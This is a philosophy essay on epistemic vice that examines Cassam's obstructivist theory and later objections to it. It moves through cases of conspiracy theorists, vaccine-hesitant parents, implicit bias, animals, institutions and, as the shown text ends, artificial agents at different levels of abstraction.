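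It is also unclear whether her failing is intellectual. Cassam says a vice of the mind must be a defect of the intellect, though he admits the boundary is hard to draw. An inability to disappoint people sounds more like a lack of nerve than a flaw in her thinking. But much the same is true of long-windedness, which Cassam counts as a vice of the mind.

### Why obstruction is not enough

Alzheimer's disease systematically destroys knowledge on a huge scale. It stops people from learning, takes away what they knew and eventually leaves them unable to tell others what they know. Yet nobody thinks it is a vice, which would be hard to explain if obstructing knowledge were enough to make something one.

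Cassam's own examples in *The Anatomy of Vice* are milder. Insomnia can make people inattentive, and blindness from birth prevents a person from knowing how things look, but neither is a defect of the intellect. Forgetfulness is closer to being one, but people can't reasonably criticise someone for it unless it shows carelessness or ill will, which is then what deserves the criticism. Cassam treats stupidity much as Driver does. Lack of intelligence is not a vice, but foolishness is, because we assume that a foolish person could have known better.

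Cassam says that epistemic vices are vices because they obstruct knowledge, but he does not think obstruction alone makes something a vice. It must also merit blame or criticism. These claims are compatible if obstruction explains what is bad about a vice and the requirement of blame or criticism separates vices from illnesses and bad luck. But the requirement does not follow from the claim about obstruction, and a philosopher who cared only about consequences would have no obvious reason to add it. It resembles Driver's rule that a useful smell cannot be a virtue, which also brought her theory closer to what people ordinarily say.

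Blame depends on responsibility, and Aristotle and Zagzebski hold that people are responsible for their vices because they acquired them through their own choices. Zagzebski points out that becoming open-minded takes time, practice and imitation. Cassam agrees about the virtue but doubts that vices work the same way, since people rarely have to train to become closed-minded.

He relies instead on people's ability to revise their traits. The change has to come through a person's own mental efforts, so insomnia is not a vice just because pills can treat it. Beatson and colleagues list the kinds of control he has in mind. Voluntary control is the kind a person has over raising her arm, and nobody can stop being arrogant that way. We have evaluative control over beliefs when we weigh evidence, as when someone hears about the traffic and changes her estimate of how long a journey will take. A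 person uses managerial control when she changes herself indirectly by changing what she does. Tanesini gives the example of someone who learns to pay attention to other people by repeating their opinions in her own words.

Cassam accepts that people may be unable to change basic dimensions of their personality, such as agreeableness. The kind adviser might argue that if agreeableness is her only fault, she may not be responsible for it. But psychologists use "agreeableness" for a general warmth towards others, and plenty of warm people manage to give bad news. She could practise by writing down her honest opinion of each plan before the client arrives. If she is able to do this and doesn't, she is probably to blame.

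Some vices keep people from noticing that they have them, which makes those vices harder to change. A closed-minded person will dismiss the suggestion that he is closed-minded. In 2016, Cassam said that we can't really expect Oliver, a conspiracy theorist, to correct defects he doesn't know about, and that Oliver might deserve criticism without deserving blame. By 2019, as Tanesini explains, Cassam held the stricter view that ignorance of a vice is no excuse if the person is at fault for being ignorant. This seems right about people who have ignored repeated warnings, but Oliver may never have heard a warning from anyone he trusts, because his friends are mostly conspiracy theorists too.

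### The Taliban recruit

The example of the man indoctrinated into dogmatism, whom Cassam would criticise but not blame, comes from Battaly. The man is a young Taliban recruit in Pakistan's Swat valley. In *The Anatomy of Vice*, Cassam points out that the recruit may not recognise his dogmatism as a fault, and that even if he did, he might have no practical way to correct it while everyone around him encouraged it. If so, he is not to blame, which raises the question of why his dogmatism should still count as a vice and not just a defect.

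Cassam first answers that dogmatism is not by nature impossible to revise. Other people can overcome their dogmatism and so can be to blame for it, which means the same vice can be blameworthy in one person and not in another. This shows why dogmatism belongs on a general list of vices. It does little to show that the recruit deserves criticism, since it applies only to people in easier circumstances.

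The second, familiar answer is that dogmatism is part of the kind of thinker the recruit is. Cassam thinks this would be true even if dogmatism were incurable in everyone. He adds that the recruit's attitude towards women can also be criticized, even though he got it from the people around him. This answer explains how dogmatism differs from blindness. Blindness affects what a person can find out, but unlike dogmatism, it is not a way of treating evidence or other people's opinions.

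However, the second answer applies only to deep vices. Zagzebski holds that virtues and vices are qualities we would mention in describing someone after their death, and Cassam rejects this because it would exclude pedantry, pretentiousness and long-windedness. These failings may be only a small part of who a person is. If a pedant deserves criticism, it must be mainly because he could stop. A fault therefore seems to meet the requirement if the person could correct it or if it is part of their character as a thinker. Philosophers have since disputed whether these two kinds of fault belong together, and how to tell which faults are deep.

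Beatson and colleagues find it odd that Cassam spends so much of the book on blame when a trait need only be open to criticism to count as a vice. One reason may be that blame is easier to justify than criticism. It is fairly clear why a person should answer for something she could have changed, but less clear what criticising the recruit for something he could not help amounts to, beyond remarking that his mind works badly.

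The kind adviser whose parents beat her for contradicting them is in a similar position. On Cassam's theory, she still has an epistemic vice if her habit is part of the kind of thinker she is. If she thinks clearly but freezes when she has to speak, the habit may be closer to a stammer, which also obstructs the sharing of knowledge but is not a vice.

### The demon's world again

Cassam designed his 2016 theory to handle the demon case. Suppose Schmalileo carelessly ignores strong evidence against one of his beliefs, but the belief is still true because the demon has made beliefs of this sort generally true. Cassam says that Schmalileo is still an irresponsible inquirer, because responsible inquirers don't ignore strong evidence. He is also an ineffective one, because effective inquiry produces knowledge, and a belief that survives only through carelessness is unjustified and so isn't knowledge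 even when it is true. Galileo lacks knowledge too, because his justified beliefs are false, but Cassam holds the demon responsible for that, not Galileo's character.

The point about irresponsibility is persuasive, but it is hardly about consequences. Ignoring evidence is a large part of what carelessness is, rather than a result of it. If Schmalileo has a vice because he ignores evidence, whatever the results, then a non-consequentialist could say the same.

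Cassam's 2019 definition mentions only knowledge, so he has to rely on the point about justification. In *The Anatomy of Vice*, he says vices could systematically do good only in a world where they led to justified beliefs as well as true ones, and he questions whether such a world is possible. He also thinks not much depends on this, because vices are defined by their impact in the real world.

B. J. C. Madison argued in 2017 that obstructivism does not escape Montmarquet's objection. Madison accepts that it improves on accounts that count true and false beliefs, and that it handles the demon case better than its closest rivals do. But Madison thinks obstructivists must still either explain why their theory lacks the counterintuitive consequences it appears to have or find another answer to the objection.

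If Schmalileo became careful, he would replace his true but unjustified beliefs with justified but false ones, and he would still know nothing. His carelessness therefore doesn't deprive him of any knowledge, so it is hard to see how it obstructs knowledge in that world. If it doesn't, it is not a vice there by the 2019 definition.

According to Cassam, a trait can obstruct knowledge by making a person's beliefs less likely to be true. Galileo's thoroughness does this in the demon's world. Cassam says that Galileo fails in spite of his thoroughness, but the demon has arranged for careful methods to give wrong answers, so the more careful Galileo is, the more often he will be wrong. This virtue avoids counting as a vice only because nobody would criticise him for it, and the requirement that vices be open to criticism was meant to exclude illnesses.

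Cassam might appeal to the word "systematically". *The Epistemic Good of Epistemic Responsibilist Virtues* distinguishes two readings of such cases, one about a single person's virtue and the other about the virtue in general. The appeal would solve the problem if the demon had interfered only with Galileo, because thoroughness would still produce knowledge for everyone else, but Montmarquet's demon has interfered with everyone.

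Appealing to the real world does not help Cassam either, because Montmarquet's demon is supposed to have rigged our own world without our noticing. If he has, the real effects of carelessness are the ones he gave it. Cassam can reply that there is surely no such demon, but his theory then makes carelessness a vice partly because the demon does not exist. Montmarquet's point was that carelessness would be a vice even if the demon did exist.

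## Objections to obstructivism, 2018–2025

Later critics of obstructivism have mostly used examples of ordinary people, such as gossips, impatient patients and timid thinkers, rather than Montmarquet's demon. Some of these people seem to have epistemic vices that don't obstruct knowledge, and others obstruct knowledge without seeming to have a vice. Critics have also attacked Cassam's requirement that a vice deserve blame or criticism.

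### Gossips and trivia lovers

In *Bad Judgement*, Crerar objects to Driver's account using the example of epistemic self-indulgence, Battaly's term for an excessive appetite for knowledge. People who fill their days with celebrity gossip and sports statistics may well end up with more true beliefs than other people, because trivial truths are easy to find. They still seem open to criticism if they neglect their health or their friends.

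Dolin argues that Cassam cannot dismiss a trivia lover's beliefs as unjustified, as he does dogmatic ones. A trivia lover may use reliable sources, reason sensibly and give up a belief when she finds out it is wrong. She then has a great deal of knowledge, and her love of trivia, if it is a vice, helped her get it.

One might reply that her habit obstructs knowledge of whatever she has no time for. If she spends an evening learning forty facts about footballers, she misses the five she could have learned about the lump on her neck. But every pursuit takes time from others, and learning Greek is not a vice just because it leaves less time for chemistry. The obstructivist has to say that the five facts are worth more than the forty. Dolin suggests this repair on Cassam's behalf, making vices systematic obstructions to valuable knowledge, but is unsure how Cassam would work it out. The repair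 is sensible, but it makes the theory less purely epistemic, since the facts about the lump are no better as knowledge than the facts about football and matter more because she wants to stay alive.

Philosophers also disagree about which kinds of knowledge to count. In *Knowing How to be Vicious*, Matthews argues that theories of epistemic vice have concentrated on truth and on knowing that something is the case, and should also include knowing how to do things. Having or developing some vices can involve such know-how. A practised bluffer, for example, knows how to change the subject.

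Kotsonis (2022), in *A novel understanding of the nature of epistemic vice*, describes three people who seek and gain non-trivial knowledge. John opens his neighbours' letters and then passes them on as if he had not read them. Nick gossips with his boss's former partner and learns that his boss is rich and has panic attacks. Gale questions her best friend about his health over dinner, in front of his new boyfriend, who knew nothing about it. Nobody else loses knowledge, and Gale's questions even inform the boyfriend.

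Kotsonis thinks these people do another kind of epistemic harm by taking away someone's choice about who knows his private business. On Kotsonis's broader definition, an epistemic vice is a trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically causes epistemic harm to its owner or to other people. Obstructing knowledge is one such harm. Kotsonis accepts that "obstructivism" would be an odd name for this view.

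Cassam's best reply is that John's failing is moral, since his neighbours know as much as they did before. Kotsonis answers that there is no sharp line between moral and intellectual vices, and that John harms his neighbours as soon as he reads their letters, whether or not he blackmails anyone. But an immediate harm need not be epistemic, since a stranger who walks uninvited into someone's house also wrongs the owner at once. Kotsonis adds that the neighbours suffer as knowers because they can no longer decide who shares their knowledge. That seems closer to losing control of one's property than to losing one's standing as a knower.

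Snooping may also obstruct knowledge by making people secretive. Gale's friend, for example, will probably tell her less next time. Some of Kotsonis's other examples also involve obstruction, such as a man who misses part of a film because his friend keeps asking him questions. Cassam's original definition already covers these. Whether snoops generally uncover more than they cause people to hide is an empirical question that invented cases cannot settle.

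### When there is nothing to learn

Dolin describes a patient who fumes while waiting for test results and demands to know what is taking so long. He cannot make the results arrive sooner, and his fuming neither delays them nor reduces what he learns. Dolin thinks that he is still intellectually impatient and deserves a mild rebuke. In another of Dolin's cases, the only people who knew a family's history have died. Some of their descendants still wonder about it, while others stop caring or decide that it was never worth knowing. Dolin finds their indifference disappointing, even though they lose no knowledge as a result.

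Counting only valuable knowledge doesn't help with these cases, because no knowledge is available in them. Dolin also points out that value affects the two failings differently. It is worse to be impatient about what someone is having for lunch than about urgent medical results, but worse to be indifferent to something profound than to something trivial.

Dolin models the objection on an argument about moral virtue. J. L. A. Garcia objected in 1997 that if benevolent people must reliably help others, then people with severe disabilities may be unable to be benevolent. Thirty years after his article on motives, Robert Adams wrote about virtues that people can have when they are nearly helpless. Dolin gives the example of gratitude towards one's carers. Hartman would say that such traits do good in nearby worlds where the people who have them are less helpless. Dolin doubts that this captures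 everything we admire in these traits.

However, a trait can systematically obstruct knowledge without doing so every time. The man who fumes in the waiting room probably also gives up on difficult books and interrupts his doctor. Dolin admits that impatience can obstruct knowledge, so Cassam can say that the man is displaying a vice that obstructs it on other occasions.

To avoid this reply, Dolin would need an example of someone who is impatient only when he is helpless. Such a person is possible, but his failing sounds more like a bad temper than an epistemic vice. Indifference to the unknowable is a better example, since someone might have it and still be curious about everything else. But people often can't tell what is unknowable. A woman who has stopped wondering about her grandparents may not notice when an archive opens its files on them. If she can never find out, many people would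 think it sensible of her to lose interest.

### Failing while trying to improve

Dolin says that premature humility and premature autonomy systematically obstruct knowledge but that neither is a vice. A prematurely humble person might be a woman whose father was a domineering know-it-all. She is determined not to be like him, and feeling sure of anything reminds her of him. She aims for humility but goes too far, dropping her beliefs too easily and forming new ones slowly. Someone who is prematurely autonomous grew up among people who taught them to believe obediently. They have broken free and started thinking for themselves, but they have not yet learned how to gather or weigh evidence, and most of their conclusions are unjustified.

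These thinkers acquired their traits partly through choice and practice, which Cassam considers unusual for vices. But they were trying to escape the vices of the people around them. They could change if someone patiently showed them how, and Dolin would not blame them unless they kept resisting such help. This seems right, but Cassam requires only that a vice merit some criticism, and he thinks even the Taliban recruit's dogmatism does. Dolin finds something dark in the recruit's dogmatism but not in the timid woman's humility.

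Dolin says the woman needs gentle guidance. A friend who offers it will have to tell her, however kindly, that she gives up her opinions too easily, which is a criticism in the ordinary sense. Dolin could answer that correcting someone need not mean thinking less of them. A piano teacher who says the left hand is too loud is not criticising the pupil's character. Similarly, one could discourage the woman's habit without criticising her, much as Fileva separates the traits we should discourage from the people we should call vicious.

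This is a good defence while she is young, but it is weaker if she is still the same at fifty. Suppose she is a nurse who notices a wrong dose on a chart and, for the third time, lets a confident doctor talk her out of it. Her colleagues may understand where the habit came from and still think it is a fault in her. The word "premature" suggests that she will grow out of it. Dolin accepts that it may be fair to criticise a surgeon who tries hard but keeps botching operations, partly because botched surgery is easy to see, whereas having too few beliefs is not. The nurse's failures are easy to see too. Sincere effort seems to excuse people mainly while we can't expect them to notice that it isn't working.

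Oliver, the conspiracy theorist, could easily be one of Dolin's prematurely autonomous thinkers, and anyone who excuses them should probably excuse him too. The same defence applies to the financial adviser who trusts her coaching book, at least until she sees her clients' losses.

Cassam could also reply that if these thinkers deserve no criticism, they do not have vices by his definition and so are not counterexamples to it. Dolin anticipates this reply and objects to how Cassam uses the requirement that people deserve criticism for their vices. On Dolin's view, a theory of vice should explain what is bad about vices, and people deserve criticism for their vices because vices are bad. Dolin thinks Cassam reverses this explanation by treating deserved criticism as part of what makes a vice bad. Dolin would allow him to use responsibility only to mark out which traits the theory is about.

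Cassam could avoid the charge by replacing the words "blameworthy" and "reprehensible" in his definition with the two conditions that he thinks justify criticism, namely that the person could have changed or that the trait is part of the kind of thinker the person is. People would then deserve criticism because they have a vice, as Dolin wants. It would also be clear that obstructivism relies on facts about a person's control and character as well as on consequences.

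### The feminist with a bias

Battaly argued in 2019 that these two conditions are a problem for Cassam's account. Her example is a "card-carrying feminist" who sincerely believes that women are as credible as men, but whose implicit bias leads her, without her noticing, to give women's word less weight than it deserves. The bias obstructs knowledge because she misses things that women could tell her. She could hardly have avoided picking it up from the society around her. But such biases are now well known, and she could do something about hers, so she is plausibly to blame if she doesn't.

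Cassam counts implicit biases as vices. He also says that whatever is blameworthy is reprehensible, so if someone is to blame for an implicit bias against women, the bias must reflect badly on the kind of thinker they are. If it doesn't, because it conflicts with everything they believe about women, then they are to blame for something that isn't reprehensible, which Cassam rules out. If it does, because it shapes what they end up believing, then it is hard to see why short-sightedness shouldn't reflect badly on people too, since it also shapes what they believe. Battaly calls this the responsibility problem, and she thinks it affects most theories on which people are responsible for traits they can't control.

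Tanesini suggests that Cassam give up the claim that whatever is blameworthy is also reprehensible. Cassam states it only once in his book, without detailed argument, and one of his own examples counts against it. He treats wishful thinking as a vice even in someone who does it only now and then. Such a person may deserve blame for a lapse that is out of character and is little evidence of what kind of thinker he is.

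An epistemic vice would then be a harmful psychological feature for which a person is to blame, open to criticism, or both. Tanesini borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's account of the "deep self" to decide which features reflect badly on someone. A feature belongs to the deep self if it helps to cause a person's cares and commitments and also fits with them. Arrogance usually belongs to the deep self, but the feminist's bias does not, because she rejects what it expresses. She can still be to blame for the bias because she has some control over it, unlike her eyesight. Cassam told Tanesini privately that he would rather say that implicit biases reflect badly on people and impairments do not.

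Because a definition with an "or" in it can look like two definitions, Tanesini explains why we would want both parts. She follows P. F. Strawson, who examined responsibility through the attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, by which people hold each other responsible. Someone who calls a man arrogant may be holding him up as a bad example, as Aesop did with the rooster who crows over a defeated rival until an eagle carries him off. It doesn't matter whether the rooster could have changed, because the warning is for everyone else. Or the speaker may be reproaching the man and expecting him to apologise or change, and only a demand for change seems to require that he be able to change.

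This explains why we criticise people in two ways, but it doesn't show that the traits we criticise are all of one kind. Obstructivism is better placed than most theories to show that, because all of these traits obstruct knowledge.

Klijnman (2025), in *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice*, keeps the claim that Tanesini drops and denies that the feminist's bias is a vice. Klijnman distinguishes the bias from testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. A biased person can avoid this injustice by catching and correcting for her bias, such as by reading applications without names. If she could do this and doesn't bother, her negligence reflects badly on her.

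Klijnman accepts that the feminist is as responsible for her bias as she would be for bad eyesight. Fricker calls this kind of responsibility "no-fault". The feminist should own up to mistakes that result from her bias, and may well regret them, but she need not be to blame for having it, just as short-sighted people are not at fault for their eyesight, though they are if they drive without their glasses. Klijnman also offers a less controversial option, drawing on Holroyd (2020), in *Implicit bias and epistemic vice*. Measured biases predict an individual's behaviour poorly but reliably indicate what happens across a group, so implicit bias may be a vice of groups.

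Klijnman's solution only requires Cassam to remove one item from his list of vices, but it does not deal with the occasional wishful thinker. Klijnman could say that a single lapse is not a vice, but Cassam thinks that people can have thinking vices without the matching character traits. Tanesini's solution therefore fits better with the range of things that Cassam calls vices. It also makes it easier to say that the kind financial adviser has an epistemic vice. If she could train herself to give bad news, her habit could count as a vice even if it reveals nothing about how she thinks.

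### Whether vices need bad motives

Dolin thinks obstructivism's troubles are a reason to take motives seriously. But motive-based accounts also have counterexamples, and *Motivational approaches to intellectual vice* (Crerar 2017) provides several of the best known. Crerar begins with the view that a vice requires a bad motive, such as wanting to believe whatever is comfortable. One counterexample is Oblomov, the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel, a young nobleman who spends much of the book in bed and is so idle that he can't decide what to think about first. He is indifferent to the truth but has no wish to avoid it, and Crerar thinks his laziness and incuriosity are plainly vices.

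A motive-based theorist can say that Oblomov has a vice because he lacks a good motive, so Crerar turns to people who have good motives. Galileo wanted to understand the heavens, but he was so sure of his own superiority that he ignored other scientists whose work could have improved his. Dave, an invented politician from a rich family, sincerely wants to know how a policy will affect people. He has grown up believing that only highly educated people who argue calmly are worth listening to, so when a marginalised group warns him that the policy will hurt them, he discounts the warning and believes his advisers. Both men are closed-minded because they think that ignoring such people is how to find the truth.

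Tanesini would say that we should not take their word for what they want. This is plausible for Galileo, who may have wanted to be the cleverest person in the room as well as to be right. A hidden motive is harder to find in Dave, because he would have listened to the group's complaints if a professor had made them.

A motive-based theorist might instead point to Dave's more immediate aims, such as preferring one group's word to another's. Crerar replies that this abandons the reason for having a motive-based theory. Such theories hold that virtue is good because it involves loving truth for its own sake, and that vice is bad because it involves some failure of that love. If Dave prefers one group's word because he loves the truth, his preference isn't bad in that way.

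Crerar thinks philosophers were wrong to assume that vice must mirror virtue. We praise a man for giving to charity only if he meant to give and had good reasons, but we may blame him for walking off with a collection box through carelessness. If virtues deserve praise and vices deserve blame, it is not surprising that virtue requires a good motive while vice doesn't require a bad one.

Crerar agrees with Cassam that a vice doesn't require a bad motive, but denies that bad effects are enough to make something a vice. Crerar doubts that Oliver has a vice, because he may just lack the ability to recognise a reliable source, which would be closer to a lack of intelligence than to a flaw of character. Dave and Galileo are different because their failings involve their values and their views of other people, and because they had every opportunity to know better.

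Dolin shows that a motive-based theory can explain the cases that trouble obstructivism. On this theory, trivia lovers want the wrong things too much, impatient people want their answers immediately, and the indifferent don't care about what they can't know. Prematurely humble people have good motives and so have no vice. Kotsonis similarly suggests that snoops' desire for knowledge is excessive because they don't restrain it. Dolin also points out that Cassam argues only that a vice doesn't need a bad motive, not that a bad motive can't be enough for one. It does seem to be enough in a demagogue who values manipulation above truth, even if his schemes happen to spread knowledge.

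Dolin therefore suggests that either bad effects or bad motives might make an intellectual vice bad. This view is attractive, but it fits awkwardly with Dolin's own example of the prematurely humble woman. Her trait has bad effects, so she would have a vice unless the theory also required her to deserve criticism. Dolin allows such a requirement only to mark out the traits under discussion, but the combined theory would need it as much as Cassam's does.

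Dave also closely resembles the prematurely autonomous thinker, since both want the truth but look for it badly. If only Dave has a vice, the likely reason is that he had good schools, expert advisers and people telling him he was wrong, not that the two had different motives.

### Cassam's warnings

Cassam has since become more cautious about accusing real people of vice. Cassam's *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy* (2023) discusses British and American parents who refused the MMR vaccine or hesitated to give it to their children. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a report by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. The journal later retracted it, and the *British Medical Journal* called it fraudulent. By 2002, uptake in Britain had fallen below 85%, well short of the 95% needed for herd immunity. Some commentators attributed the parents' behaviour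 to gullibility or dogmatism.

Cassam argues that this is often a mistake, drawing on interviews and fieldwork by Jennifer Reich and by Melissa Leach and James Fairhead. Many of the parents were hard to persuade. They distrusted drug companies and did not simply take their doctors' word. Many of those Reich studied had no opinion about the vaccine before they had children, so they had no earlier belief to be dogmatic about. They spent a lot of time on the official advice even when they ended up rejecting it. They also wanted to know whether the vaccine was safe for their own child, and did not think figures for the whole population showed this. Cassam accepts that some parents overestimated their expertise and that vice may explain some of the refusals.

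Cassam adds that people who make such accusations can be overconfident and arrogant themselves. Their accusations can also obstruct knowledge of other people, because someone who attributes a mother's decision to gullibility has little reason to ask what the mother was thinking. He recommends trying to understand people from their own point of view, which he calls *Verstehen*. In a 2024 article he says that only direct engagement with the accused can reveal the motives and thinking that might clear them.

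Dolin finds this caution puzzling, since on Cassam's theory motives don't affect whether a trait is a vice. If good motives are no defence, there seems to be no need to ask about them before accusing someone. Dolin thinks Cassam should either explain his caution in terms of obstruction or give motives a role in his theory, and would prefer the second.

Cassam could answer this objection fairly well. Motives can be evidence of which trait a person has, even if they don't make it a vice. If a mother refuses the vaccine because her older child reacted badly to one, she may be cautious rather than gullible, and the only way to find out is to ask her. Most of what Cassam says in the parents' defence is about how they inquired, which matters on any version of obstructivism.

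Cassam's view of the parents conflicts more seriously with what he said about Oliver. He argues that the parents' trust was too selective to be gullibility, because a real character trait would not be limited to a few sources. But Oliver trusts conspiracy websites and distrusts engineers, and Cassam called him gullible. Either Oliver isn't gullible, or some of the parents may have been.

Cassam also suggests that the parents showed intellectual virtues, such as thinking for themselves, and that these virtues can lead to false beliefs in particular cases because they are only generally beneficial. Yet he says that thinking for oneself can be disastrous for someone who lacks the necessary background knowledge. Thinking for oneself may do good overall, but doing so about immunology without training mostly leads to mistakes. The parents' conduct fits both descriptions, so an obstructivist needs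 a way to decide which one to judge them by. Cassam does not resolve this difficulty, which Adams also faced in 1976 with a wife's wish to protect her husband.

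## Whether animals, institutions and machines can have vices

The gossips, impatient patients and timid thinkers that Cassam's critics argue about are all people. Suppose a hospital thermometer reads one degree too low, and over a winter the nurses who rely on it send home sixty feverish patients. The thermometer systematically obstructs knowledge and does serious harm, but nobody would say it has a vice. A motive-based account can easily explain why, since a thermometer has no motives, but a consequence-based account needs a different explanation.

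### What excludes the thermometer

Driver's answer is that only something with a mind can have a vice. This excludes thermometers and hurricanes, and perhaps government departments, but it doesn't settle which features of a creature with a mind can be vices. Under this requirement alone, a person's red hair could presumably be a vice if it made crowds riot.

Requiring the trait itself to be psychological would exclude red hair, but not the forgetfulness that comes with Alzheimer's disease.

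Cassam's requirement that a vice merit blame or criticism excludes this forgetfulness. It seems to exclude the thermometer too, although a nurse can rightly criticise the thermometer as useless. Cassam means a narrower kind of criticism, which applies when someone could have corrected a fault or when the fault is part of the kind of thinker they are. The thermometer can't recalibrate itself, and although reading low may be as central to it as dogmatism is to the Taliban recruit, it isn't a thinker. So the requirement excludes the thermometer only because Cassam already assumes that anything with a vice can think.

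A consequence-based theorist could defend these limits by saying that we reserve "vice" for faults we reproach the bearer for, whereas we just replace a faulty thermometer. Animals, institutions and some machines are harder to place, because we treat them partly as things to reproach and partly as things to replace.

### Animals

Riders say a horse has a vice if it habitually bites or kicks, but they don't usually mean that the horse is to blame. Philosophers are more reluctant to talk this way. Rowlands (2012), in *Virtue Ethics and Animals*, defines a moral vice as a bad, unworthy or blameworthy character trait. Such a trait consists of stable dispositions to behave in certain ways, together with the judgments and emotions that go with them. The same holds for virtues, so a woman who refrains from stealing only because she is terrified of being caught lacks the virtue of honesty.

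Rowlands describes an elephant called Grace, who lifted a dying matriarch, Eleanor, back to her feet and pushed her gently to get her walking. When Eleanor fell again, Grace shrieked, kept trying to raise her and stayed beside her for another hour as night fell. Rowlands says that if Grace were human, we would take this as partial evidence of compassion and look at how she treated others to confirm it.

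Rowlands believes that animals can have virtues and vices, but thinks others who share this view have underestimated its difficulties. If animals are moral agents, they seem to be responsible for what they do, yet few people want to bring back the courts that once tried and executed animals. Aristotle also requires a virtuous agent to know that her action is virtuous, to choose it for that reason, and to have practical wisdom, which directs kind feelings towards the right objects in the right amount. An animal like Grace may have only the feelings. Rowlands thinks all these difficulties come from the idea that humans can be virtuous because they control their motivations, and he believes this control is an illusion.

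An externalist about virtue can avoid these difficulties without saying anything about control. If Driver is right about Huckleberry Finn's sympathy and Phineas Gage's vices, it doesn't matter that Grace never reflects on compassion or that nobody can hold her responsible. She has a mind, and her trait is a virtue if it systematically leads elephants like her to do good. The trait did little for Eleanor, but it might often help a fallen calf.

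This creates a problem for the externalist when it comes to vice. A cat that plays with a half-dead mouse causes a great deal of suffering, and most cats do this. If the suffering of mice counts, nearly every cat may have a vice, even if cats don't know that mice can suffer. Someone who finds this absurd could adopt Rowlands's requirement that a vice include certain judgments and emotions, but this brings back much of what the externalist wanted to leave out.

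Animals can also have bad habits of thought. Suppose that for years a dog chases a ball every time its owner pretends to throw one. The dog is gullible in a fairly plain sense, and its gullibility keeps it from knowing where the ball is. Most owners seem to find this endearing, so it may not meet Cassam's further condition that a vice reflect badly on whoever has it.

### Institutions

In 2020 an official review examined how the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had failed to safeguard the immigration status of the "Windrush generation" of British Caribbeans. The review criticised the ministry's "institutional ignorance and thoughtlessness" and its resistance to contrary views. Kidd, in *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* (2021), reads this as accusing the ministry itself of thoughtlessness, dogmatism and closed-mindedness. He points out that such accusations are only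 rhetoric if institutions cannot have vices.

Perhaps the review was really describing the officials. *Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice* grants that the view that a group's vice is just the vices of its members is initially very plausible. Miranda Fricker argues against it in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009), using the example of an amateur dramatics society's committee. Each member might privately be glad to see the society fold, because on Thursday evenings it occupies the town hall and all the parking places. But as committee members they have committed themselves to keeping it alive, so the committee cares about the society even if none of them does privately.

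Fricker takes the idea of joint commitment from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A group has a motive when its members openly and jointly commit to pursuing an end for a certain reason, and they owe one another an explanation if they back out. If the motive is good and the group reliably achieves its end, the group has a virtue. Fricker says the same account works for vice if we substitute a bad motive.

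Some group features arise without any such commitment. Fricker imagines a jury of bigots whose prejudices happen to cancel out, so they reach a fair verdict. She says the jury has only a "shadow version" of fair-mindedness, because nothing in it responds to the demands of fairness. Groups can have shadow versions of vices too.

Suppose the financial advisers at a firm all write candid letters to their clients, but three departments each delete one discouraging sentence from every letter to save space. The clients receive only praise, although nobody at the firm has committed to flattering anyone. On Fricker's 2009 account, the firm seems to have only the appearance of a vice. But its clients lose their pensions just as the kind adviser's clients do, so on a purely consequence-based account its habit is as bad as hers.

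Fricker's later work makes more room for cases like this. In her 2021 chapter on "inferential inertia", a sluggishness in drawing conclusions, she describes an institution's ethos as the collective counterpart of a person's character. The ethos consists of the institution's shared motives and values that are stable over time and would survive some changes in circumstances. By the definition that Kidd quotes, an institution displays an epistemic vice when there are "culpable lapses" in its collective epistemic motivations and goals or in how it carries them out.

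The ethos therefore replaces motive in only one half of the definition. Kidd illustrates the difference with a government department that keeps publishing inaccurate information about its own work. In one version, the department has outdated systems, poor communication between staff and no clear guidelines about accuracy. In the other, a newly elected party wants to suppress embarrassing facts and hide how little money it gives the department. Only the second department has bad motives, but both can have vices. Kidd notes that an institution's bad performance is easier to show than its bad motives, but that examining its motives can reveal more about what is wrong with it, such as its hostility to the truth.

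Unlike the thermometer, the first department can meet the "culpable" condition. Its lapse is culpable if its managers have known about the errors for years and never asked for better systems. If they did ask and the treasury refused every request, the treasury is a better candidate for the vice.

In *Institutionalized Testimonial Injustices*, Fricker (2023) no longer insists on this condition. She says that an institution has a vice if it has stable bad processes, a stable bad ethos, or both, and she stays neutral on whether it must be culpable. Her main example is American police interrogation. Police in all fifty states may legally lie to adult suspects to get a confession, and many suspects don't know this. An officer who follows the recommended procedure may have no wish to convict an innocent person, but Fricker thinks the procedure itself embodies an epistemic vice.

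However, a thermometer that always reads low also has something like a stable bad process. Fricker could reply that we care about the values that institutions of justice act on, as well as their results, and that thermometers have no values. This is plausible about the police, but it makes the account depend mostly on ethos again. A department that sincerely values accuracy but has very poor computers might then be merely dysfunctional, a description that Fricker allows her readers to prefer.

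Institutions may meet Cassam's control condition more easily than many people do. Kidd describes how an institution's ethos can deteriorate when it forces out conscientious officials, warns staff not to "rock the boat" or celebrates people who behave badly. He says Tony Blair's government became so concerned with spin that it cared more about looking competent than performing well. Somebody can usually change a promotion rule or a press strategy, whereas the Taliban recruit may have no practical way to change himself.

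### Artificial agents

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that a computer program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they call "mind-less morality". Floridi restates the argument with many examples in a 2014 chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

The argument starts from the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. A collector may describe a car by its anti-theft device and previous owner, a mechanic by its engine, and an economist by its market value. All three descriptions can be correct. Floridi and Sanders think we can't say whether something is an agent until we specify the level at which we describe it.

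Something is an agent at a given level if it is interactive (it and its environment can act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). The hospital thermometer changes only in response to temperature and never learns, so it is not an agent. Floridi says the same of a thermostat that monitors patients' well-being, unless it can act autonomously and revise its criteria for operating.

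Floridi shows how much the level matters by describing Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, he removes the beads for the moves Menace made, and after a draw or a win, he adds more. An observer can't see Menace learn in a single game, but over a whole tournament its play improves, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who can see the beads sees a fixed procedure updating the contents of the boxes, and at that level Menace is not adaptable and so not an agent.

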